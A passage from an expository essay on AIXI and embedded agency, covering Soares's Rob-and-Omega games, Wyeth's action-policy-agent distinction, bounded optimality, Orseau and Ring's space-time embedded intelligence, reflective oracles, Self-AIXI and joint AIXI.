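A simplified case shows how an approximation can keep making errors that the exact mixture would correct. Suppose two designers use different languages. A fair coin has a short program in one, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a short program in the other. To save computing time, each designer keeps only the short program. One predictor then gives heads a probability of 50% on every toss and the other gives it 70%, however much data they see. If the true figure is 70%, the first predictor's squared error, added over heads and tails, is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 per toss, or 80 after 1,000 tosses, and the total grows without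 limit. For the exact mixture, Veness and colleagues bound the expected total over all time by $K\ln 2$, where $K$ is the length of the true environment's shortest program. If that program is 100 bits long, the expected total is at most about 69.

Neth concludes that supporters must either give up convergence or accept a theory that is essentially uncomputable and cannot guide any person or machine. Giving up convergence leaves the choice of language as a subjective element that data may never remove.

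The second conclusion seems too strong. Two chess programs that search to different depths may forever choose different moves in the same position, yet the people who wrote them still used minimax as a guide. Neth's argument does threaten the claim that approximations inherit a neutral starting point, though for AIXI the dogmatic prior had already undermined that claim. A defender can accept that the standard is relative to a prior and still use it as a guide, but must then justify the prior on other grounds.

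### Agents that could be better

A machine that falls short of AIXI could try to come closer by improving itself. AIXI's formula doesn't cover self-improvement, since AIXI has nothing to improve. Wyeth suggests viewing self-improvement as a way to turn a weak approximation of AIXI into a stronger one with outside tools. He doubts that machines need it to reach human level. He hopes to prove that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, because he wants to delay machines that can.

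Critics answer that every real agent is in the position AIXI never occupies. AIXI*tl* may follow a different program at every step, but the procedure that selects them stays the same. One commenter on Wyeth's argument added that the question becomes pressing at approximately the human level. People already work on their own thinking skills, and software could do so more safely by changing a copy and keeping a backup. Teams of artificial engineers could also build their own successors.

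In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger considers rewarding AIXI*tl* for anything that looks like an upgrade to its hardware. He objects, as he did to punishment, that it would learn only what its programmers reward. He also imagines AIXI running on an immortal computer outside the world and building ordinary computable agents to work inside the world. He thinks AIXI would soon learn not to build agents that share its Cartesian boundary. If he is right, AIXI's own choices would give designers a reason not to copy it too closely.

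### When another party reads the code

An agent may need to change its own program for reasons other than becoming smarter. In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares describes a trade between two robots, Rob and Omega, in a simulated world where others can inspect a robot's program. Rob carries cargo worth \$1 and Omega's is worth \$100. Omega will give up its cargo if Rob first commits to dropping its own. Omega lacks the resources to simulate Rob, so it checks that the first eight registers, or storage slots, of Rob's computer contain a simple program that will drop the cargo and do nothing else that turn.

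A short fixed program wins this game, but AIXI*tl* never does, no matter how many times it plays or how long it has to learn, because it controls only the register that holds Rob's next command. Its actions cannot change the other registers, which hold AIXI*tl* itself.

This shows that a physical AIXI*tl* is not "superior to every program of the same size and speed". It does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because the theorem compares provable estimates of reward in worlds that respond only to actions, and Omega responds to the program behind the actions.

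Soares's second game needs nobody to read any code. Rob can cooperate or work out how to exploit Omega, which takes a long computation.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | 3 for Rob, 0 for Omega | 1 each |

A cautious Omega defects whenever Rob's computer heats up. AIXI*tl* runs a vast number of programs before every action, so its computer is always hot and it gets a payoff of 1. An agent that could stop thinking for a while would get 2.

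Commenters raised two good objections. One was that the short program wins because its author knew the rules, and that any agent that could rewrite itself before learning them would probably break itself. The other was a proposal to let AIXI*tl* output a whole new program as its action. The computer would run that program and then restore AIXI*tl* from a backup. Omega checks only eight registers, so the backup could sit in a ninth, and Rob could win. The commenter granted that AIXI*tl* still wouldn't understand that it might die, or that something might damage the backup. Soares replied to such proposals that one can probably make such variants useful, but only with a lot of extra work, and that a model made for studying self-modification would be easier to use.

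### Three different problems

Wyeth's first reply to Soares is that no program computes AIXI, so it makes no sense to imagine an adversary reading its code. He acknowledges that Soares mostly avoids this mistake by discussing AIXI*tl*, but then the result may depend on how one approximates AIXI. This reply therefore defends the exact standard but not its approximations.

Wyeth also thinks such situations almost never arise. A person would do no better if a doctor offered a cure only to patients whose brain scans showed a certain pattern, since we cannot set our own neurons. At best we can direct our attention, and Wyeth suggests giving a practical agent a similar ability to choose its own computations. The comparison fits people better than software, which its owners can inspect and copy. Wyeth would leave that risk to security engineers.

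His most useful reply is the distinction he draws in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Finding the best action, finding the best policy and finding the best agent to build are different problems, because each allows the world to respond to more of the agent than the one before.

| Problem | What the world can respond to | An example | General solution, according to Wyeth |
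|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Actions | Which command should Rob send? | Arguably AIXI |
| Best policy | Also the rule that selects the actions | How should one choose if someone has predicted the choice? | None so far |
| Best agent | Also the program and its hardware | What should Rob's registers contain? | None |

The usual example for policies is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put \$1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box, which holds \$1,000. Taking both seems better, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But if the predictor works by simulating you, Wyeth says, you may be the simulation. If the probability of that is 50% and you care about the real player's winnings, taking one box gains \$500,000 on average and gives up \$500. An agent that judges actions only by their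 effects, as AIXI does, then also takes one box. This argument fails if the predictor reads your neurons without simulating you.

Wyeth does not expect a solution as general as AIXI to the problem of which agent is best to build, because the answer depends on the details of the world. The best thing to build may not even be intelligent. If a flood is coming, for example, it may be a boat. He would start from the theory of actions and correct it where its assumptions fail. *Coherent Care*, a later essay on decision theory, distinguishes three goals for the field that roughly correspond to Wyeth's problems.

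Stated precisely, the defence is that AIXI is a standard for actions, whereas Soares's games are about agents. Soares anticipated something like this. He accepts that AIXI could find the winning program if it sat outside the game and chose what to write in Rob's registers, because writing the program would then be an action. The backup proposal works the same way. So whether a question is about actions or agents depends partly on what engineers connect to the output, and AIXI's formula takes that connection as given.

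### Language models

As far as the training task goes, Wyeth is right that the usual training of language models does not address embedding either. A model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and this task does not refer to the computer that runs the model.

But he also suspects that AIXI is not the closest idealization of agents built from language models. A language model's earlier outputs are part of the text it continues, so its actions and percepts form a single sequence, as they do for joint AIXI. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter proved that an adversary can mislead joint AIXI, which gives his remark some support because it shows that merging actions and percepts does not by itself solve the problem. Their proofs concern an idealized agent, so they do not settle how a trained language model behaves. A language model's training text also describes computers, power cuts and language models,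 so the model may learn that it is a program that someone can switch off, even though nobody designed the training task to teach this.

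## Standards proposed for agents that are part of their world

If AIXI is a standard only for agents whose surroundings cannot alter how they choose, judging a robot requires a different standard. Researchers have proposed several, and Hutter has co-written papers on some of them. Two of the proposals rank whole programs instead of individual actions. The others mostly keep AIXI's way of choosing but change what the agent can believe about itself.

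### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell proposed a standard called bounded optimality in 1995, before AIXI existed. It starts from a particular machine with a limited speed and memory, and ranks the programs that this machine can run. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), describe how it works. Between one percept and the next, the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds. If the program has not produced an action by then, the machine takes a default action, and the program continues its calculation in the next interval. The best policy is

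$$\pi^* \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\;\sum_{q} p(q)\,u\bigl(h(\pi,q)\bigr).$$

Here $\Pi^M$ is the set of policies that the machine $M$ can carry out, $p(q)$ is the probability of the environment $q$, and $u(h(\pi,q))$ is the utility of the history that $\pi$ produces in $q$.

Suppose one program always finds the best action, worth 1, but takes four intervals to find it and earns nothing from the default action in the meantime. This program averages 0.25 per interval, so it ranks below another that follows a rule of thumb and earns 0.6 every interval. On a machine four times as fast, the first program would earn 1 per interval and rank higher. AIXI's formula would come last on either machine, because it would compute forever and never act.

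A limited agent can meet this standard exactly, since the maximum covers only programs that the machine can run. The standard also ranks programs by how much reward they get, whereas AIXI*tl* ranks them by how much they can be proved to get. Orseau and Ring extend the definition to programs that rewrite themselves, so that it covers self-improvement, which AIXI's formula does not cover. At each step, such a program outputs an action and the program to use next, within the same limits of time and memory.

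Russell's bounded optimality drops the assumption of unlimited computing but keeps the Cartesian boundary, so the machine is still outside its environment, where an anvil can't reach it. MIRI's researchers wanted to keep the assumption and drop the boundary.

### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. They first moved the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes the program it will use next, and the environment determines which program it gets, which may be the one it proposed, an upgrade from its engineers, or scrambled bits. A machine outside the environment still runs the program. In the final version the environment runs it too, so the agent has only as much computing time as the environment provides. This version has no separate actions and percepts, because the environment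 can read and write the agent's memory like any other part of itself.

This leaves only $\pi_t$, the agent's bits at step $t$. The best starting program is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

The function $\rho$ gives the probability that the world puts the agent in a particular next state, given its earlier states. Step $t$ has weight $\gamma_t$, and $u$ is a utility function. The starting program may have at most $\tilde l$ bits, because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long.

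AIXI's formula maximizes at every future step, whereas Orseau and Ring's maximizes only once, at the start, and then sums over what the world may do. They conclude that only the programmers who write the first program make a genuine choice, and add that these programmers are also part of the world.

This formula has no record of actions, so engineers who use it don't have to decide whether to record the intended or the executed action. It treats a blow to the computer as a change from one string of bits to another. If $\rho$ predicts that programs that play with anvils tend to end up as scrambled bits, and $u$ gives scrambled bits a low value, those programs score badly. The formula also applies to Soares's question of what to put in Rob's registers.

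Orseau and Ring illustrate their standard with a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The agent starts as a small square of cells and receives a utility of 1 for each step that a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose that an unprotected heart has a 10% chance of destruction at each step and a heart behind a solid wall has a 1% chance. The unprotected heart survives 9 steps on average and the walled one 99. A program that detects and avoids gliders might last longer still, but it would need more cells than a wall.

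Orseau and Ring expect sophisticated behaviour only if $\tilde l$ is large enough. Below that size, the best agent may be a wall, just as Wyeth's answer to a coming flood was a boat. A wall or a boat may be a reasonable thing to build, but it is strange for a proposed definition of intelligence to select one.

Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's formula has consequences for almost any task, such as preferring simple hypotheses and exploring when the information is worth the reward given up to get it. Orseau and Ring's formula is correct, but it has no comparable consequences until someone supplies $\rho$, and they concede that we "greatly lack insight" into it.

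They also show that, without assumptions about the world, no agent whose code is part of the environment can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. For any such agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Unlike AIXI's environments, which can punish an agent only for its actions, this one can punish it for its code, so two programs that always act alike may get opposite rewards.

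*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from a similar picture, in which the environment is a computation that also simulates the agent. It uses the environment as the reference machine, so a string's complexity is the length of the shortest instructions that would make this world produce it. This is less arbitrary than choosing a programming language, but an agent that doesn't yet know what world it is in can't use that world to set its prior.

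### Putting the agent inside its own hypothesis class

Another approach keeps AIXI's rule for choosing but enlarges its hypothesis class to include worlds that contain AIXI. The obvious way to do this fails because an agent that chooses optimally over the larger class is usually harder to compute than anything in that class, so the larger class doesn't contain the agent either.

Game theorists had run into the same regress. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn by Bayesian reasoning in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. They assumed that each player gives some prior probability to what the others actually do, which they called a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange when every player's best strategy depends on what the others believe about that player. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025),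 in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare the problem to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by considering what the opponent expects him to think.

Reflective oracles stop the regress. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced them in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). One gives the oracle $O$ a program $T$, which may use chance and may itself consult the oracle, together with an input $x$ and a number $p$. The question is whether $T$ will print 1 with a probability above $p$. If $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ is that probability and $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)$ is the probability of printing 0, the oracle must satisfy

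$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0.$$

In all other cases, the definition allows any answer, including a random one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why this matters, using a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then does the opposite. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability 1/2, and the definition permits a coin toss in that case.

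Now let the hypothesis class contain every environment that a program with access to $O$ can compute. Leike and his co-authors prove that the universal mixture over this class also belongs to the class. They then show that the oracle is all an agent needs in order to choose optimally. Suppose the actions α and β have values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that prints 1 with probability

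$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr)$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. For values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the answer may be random, but then either action is equally good. Ties were one of the obstacles that kept the original AIXI above the limit computable level, and here they do no harm.

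The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, makes choices that are no harder to compute than its environments, so its class of environments includes worlds in which it exists. The class also includes worlds containing any computable modification of the agent, which fills a gap in AIXI's beliefs about damage. For example, AIXI has no exact hypothesis about a robot that loses a day's percepts and then carries on choosing as AIXI would, but reflective AIXI has one. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, researchers at MIRI, first constructed this agent in 2015, so the critics built a better standard as well as asking for one.

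This fixes only part of the problem, because the agent's actions are still an input to every environment in the class. Reflective AIXI can predict exactly what the damaged robot will do, but it represents that robot as another agent that takes over its body.

### Which oracle?

Leike and his co-authors proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure builds it up by trial and error:

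1. Put all possible questions in a list.
2. Guess the oracle's answers to the first $k$ questions. Each guess is a probability of answering 1, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, using the guessed answers, and reject the guesses if the programs' outputs already contradict them.
4. Extend guesses that pass to $k+1$ questions, with finer rounding. If no extension passes, go back and try other guesses.

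At each length there are finitely many guesses to try, and since a reflective oracle exists, some line of guesses never fails. The search therefore goes back past any given question only finitely many times, and its answers eventually settle. But even ten questions have $1025^{10}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sets of guesses. Wyeth and Hutter still count the result strongly in the agent's favour, because one can stop the procedure at any time and get a provisional answer.

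Many oracles satisfy the definition. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, and then print the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always prints 1, so the answer is right. Always answering 0 is right for the same reason, and so is tossing a fair coin. Programs that run forever leave even more freedom, since the oracle can assign their missing probability to either output. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are therefore not limit computable.

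Someone who adopts reflective AIXI as a standard therefore has to choose an oracle as well as a reference machine. With several agents, the choice of oracle can also determine what they do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and a shared oracle can determine which side they choose. If they consult different oracles, they may crash even though both have coherent expectations. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify between separate players. They find it sensible for one agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture.

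A bad prior can still mislead an agent that belongs to its own class. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, though either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Yet Leike and his co-authors show that if neither knows what game they are playing, dogmatic priors can keep both of them doing this forever. Players who use Thompson sampling approach an equilibrium, but they also try things that may ruin them.

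The 2015 paper suggested using reflective oracles to model a predictor that is part of the environment it predicts. Researchers are still working on this approach, as in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026).

### An agent uncertain about its own policy

AIXI plans as if it will choose perfectly at every later step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent in 2023 that predicts its later choices instead. Self-AIXI has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ (zeta) over policies, one of which may be its own. It learns about its policy by watching what it does, much as it learns about the world. At each step it chooses

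$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_{a}\, V_\xi^{\zeta}(h\,a),$$

the action with the highest expected reward if it afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

Suppose an agent has two moves left. Action A leads to a difficult position, where the right move gives a reward of 1 and the wrong move gives 0. Action B gives 0.7 for certain. AIXI values A at 1, since it will find the right move. If Self-AIXI expects from its record to find such moves 60% of the time, it values A at 0.6 and chooses B. Once it has improved to 90%, it chooses A.

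Self-AIXI works on a similar principle to the Sarsa program that learned to leave the whisky alone, which suggests that it may cope better with damage than AIXI does. The policies in its mixture can depend on anything in the history, so one of them might be "choose well until something hits the processor, and at random after that". If engineers tap the processor and the record shows the wrong arm movements that result, this policy gains weight, and Self-AIXI's estimate of the value of dropping an anvil on the processor falls. AIXI learned nothing from the same record of executed actions. Recording intended actions would create the opposite problem, because Self-AIXI's record would then show a policy that always works. This is an inference from the definition, and Catt and his co-authors do not discuss damage of this kind.

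"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, under two assumptions. The first is that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The paper did not construct an interesting class for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using all policies that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. The second is a technical condition on how the agent would do after actions it doesn't take. The paper conjectures that Self-AIXI normally meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this for any choice of policies and environments. They also correct an equation that left out what the agent's latest action reveals about its policy.

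In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. Catt and colleagues think Self-AIXI is attractive mainly for practical reasons. AIXI repeats its whole search at every step, while Self-AIXI stores what it has learned about good choices in its predictions. Designers could use powerful sequence predictors, such as language models, to make those predictions.

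As a standard, though, Self-AIXI differs little from AIXI. Catt and colleagues still call AIXI the gold standard and treat convergence to it as the proof of their agent's quality. If their convergence theorem holds, the two agents end up earning the same reward by different methods. The theorem also assumes that Self-AIXI takes the actions it selects, so it does not cover the damaged robot, for which self-prediction would be most useful.

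### One sequence for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent and the world as independent, which a physical agent and its surroundings are not. Joint AIXI has no such division, since it predicts actions and percepts as one sequence and then chooses the action with the best predicted consequences. The weight of a program $\nu_i$ after the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$ is

$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t) \;=\; \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)},$$

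where $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over sequences. In contrast to AIXI's weights, this one rises when the program predicted the agent's actions well.

A simplified example shows how actions can distort what the agent believes. Each action is a bit, which the world repeats as the next percept. One program describes this correctly but treats each action as a coin toss. A rival starts with a thousandth of its weight, predicts every action correctly, and is right about the first ten percepts but wrong about the eleventh. Each action halves the first program's weight relative to the rival's. Eleven actions come before the eleventh percept, so by then the rival has gained a factor of 2,048 and has about twice the first program's weight. Joint AIXI gives the correct eleventh percept a probability of only about 33%. AIXI would give it 99.9%, because it ignores how well programs predict actions.

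One rival would not do lasting damage. A program that predicted the same actions and also copied them correctly would gain just as much weight. Wyeth and Hutter proved, however, that a suitable sequence of actions can keep misleading joint AIXI in this world. As the sequence goes on, the total probability that the agent's mixture gives to the correct percepts falls to zero:

$$\xi^U(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

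Their proof adapts a result about predicting selected bits from a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who found that a universal predictor can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it.

Rescaling the mixture's probabilities to sum to 1 makes joint AIXI's predictions correct in the long run in any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. For example, if the mixture gives the next bit a probability of 0.6 of being 0 and 0.2 of being 1, the missing 0.2 is the probability that the sequence ends. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

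It is also unclear how much the failure matters for an agent that picks its own actions. No computable sequence of actions can produce the failure, so an ordinary program choosing the actions could not cause it. But joint AIXI's choices are not computable, so this limit doesn't rule out joint AIXI causing the failure itself. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would ever choose a misleading sequence.

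They also describe a mixture that includes joint programs but gives them no credit for predicting actions correctly. Up to a constant factor, it assigns every series of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's. It may be a better starting point, though they mention it only in passing. They think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to treat actions as inputs. On this account, the Cartesian boundary was more a way to keep the mathematics manageable than a claim about minds.

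### Playing against a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and co-authors including Hutter, develops the idea of joint prediction much further. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and everything around it. The agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about the world, particularly about other agents that resemble it.

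They argue that such resemblance follows from preferring simple hypotheses. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with two different agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies might need only 1,010, since the second agent can be described as a repeat of the first. There are about $2^{1000}$ possible programs for the second agent, so the universes with different agents still outweigh the one with copies by about a thousand to one. If a copy had no shorter description, the odds of meeting one would be one in $2^{1000}$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

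This matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more, so causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, recommends defection. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. If $q$ is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting $5(1-q)+q$. Cooperating is better news if

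$$3q > 5-4q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac57 \approx 0.71.$$

An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself has $q = 1$ and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues regard this as rational for embedded agents, since the agents' choices are correlated.

They define two kinds of equilibrium to replace Nash equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each does as well as it can given its own beliefs about that similarity. They prove that their agents converge to approximately the subjective kind if each agent's hypothesis class contains the true universe. They use reflective oracles to meet this condition for a class that includes all computable universes.

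"Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence" suggests that its theory may set "a gold standard for embedded multi-agent learning". The theory goes well beyond AIXI in dealing with interactions between agents. But a subjective equilibrium is only as good as the agents' beliefs, and an agent may keep false beliefs about actions it never takes. Evidential reasoning also brings back the puzzle of the agent that avoids the right-hand path because it reasons that only a damaged agent would take it.

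In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal theory of learning for agents that are part of nature. It departs further from AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter set it aside because they were looking for the most direct modification of AIXI.

### Whether an embedded ideal can exist

Some people doubt that anyone can define an ideal embedded agent the way Hutter defined AIXI, as the agent that gets the highest score. They argue that an embedded agent should be able to reason correctly about its own origins. If it were the best of all possible agents, some process must have listed all the candidates, scored them and picked the winner, and no physical world could contain such a process. An ideal agent that reasoned carefully would therefore conclude that it was not ideal. Real agents come from messy processes such as evolution and engineering, so at most one can define what makes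 an agent good enough.

One reply is that AIXI's class includes worlds of any size, and some have room for the search. This is mathematically true but doesn't help in our world, where even AIXI*tl* would take far longer than the age of the universe to search through 100-bit programs.

A stronger reply is that something can be the best without anyone having searched for it. Every town has a tallest resident, even if nobody has measured them all. There are finitely many programs of up to 100 bits, so for a given $\rho$ and $u$ at least one has the highest expected score, and a programmer might happen to write it. Orseau and Ring make a related point about self-rewriting programs with limited resources. Their definition of the best one is uncomputable, but the program that meets it is an ordinary one that runs within its limits. That program would have good reason to think it probably wasn't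 the best, and this belief need not make it act any worse.

The doubt has more force against some of the standards than others, because they differ in who has to find the maximum.

| Standard | What the maximum is over | Who has to find it |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Actions, now and at every later step | The agent, at every step |
| Reflective AIXI | The same | The agent, with an oracle |
| Self-AIXI | The next action only | The agent, at every step |
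| Bounded optimality | Programs that a given machine can run | The designer, once |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | Starting programs up to a given length | The designer, once |

No physical machine can carry out AIXI's maximization exactly, so a machine that believed its choices came from that calculation would be wrong about how it makes them. The best program by Russell's standard, or by Orseau and Ring's, might not maximize anything.

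The right action often depends on the agent's limitations, so a standard for physical agents has to take them into account, as bounded optimality does. Suppose that crossing a gorge on a tightrope is worth 10, falling is worth 0, and walking around is worth 5. A walker who never falls should cross, but someone who falls 60% of the time can expect only 4 from trying and should walk around. A defender of an ideal like AIXI can answer that the ideal is an abstract calculation, which physical agents only approximate, and that we can still judge them by it, as we use arithmetic to tell when a pocket calculator is wrong. This comparison fails because the calculator's limitations don't change the right answer to a sum.

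Such a standard is harder to apply than to define. To check whether a robot meets Orseau and Ring's standard, someone would have to know $\rho$ for our world and calculate what that world would do with every possible starting program. Nobody inside the world can do this completely, because the calculation would have to include the person doing it. Engineers can test two programs and estimate which is better, but they can't learn from this how far either is from the best possible program.

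People who prefer to define "good enough" have tried to work out what kinds of agent realistic selection processes would produce. They don't have to find a maximum, but they still have to specify what an agent should be good enough for and in what sort of world, so they need a $u$ and a $\rho$ as much as Orseau and Ring do.
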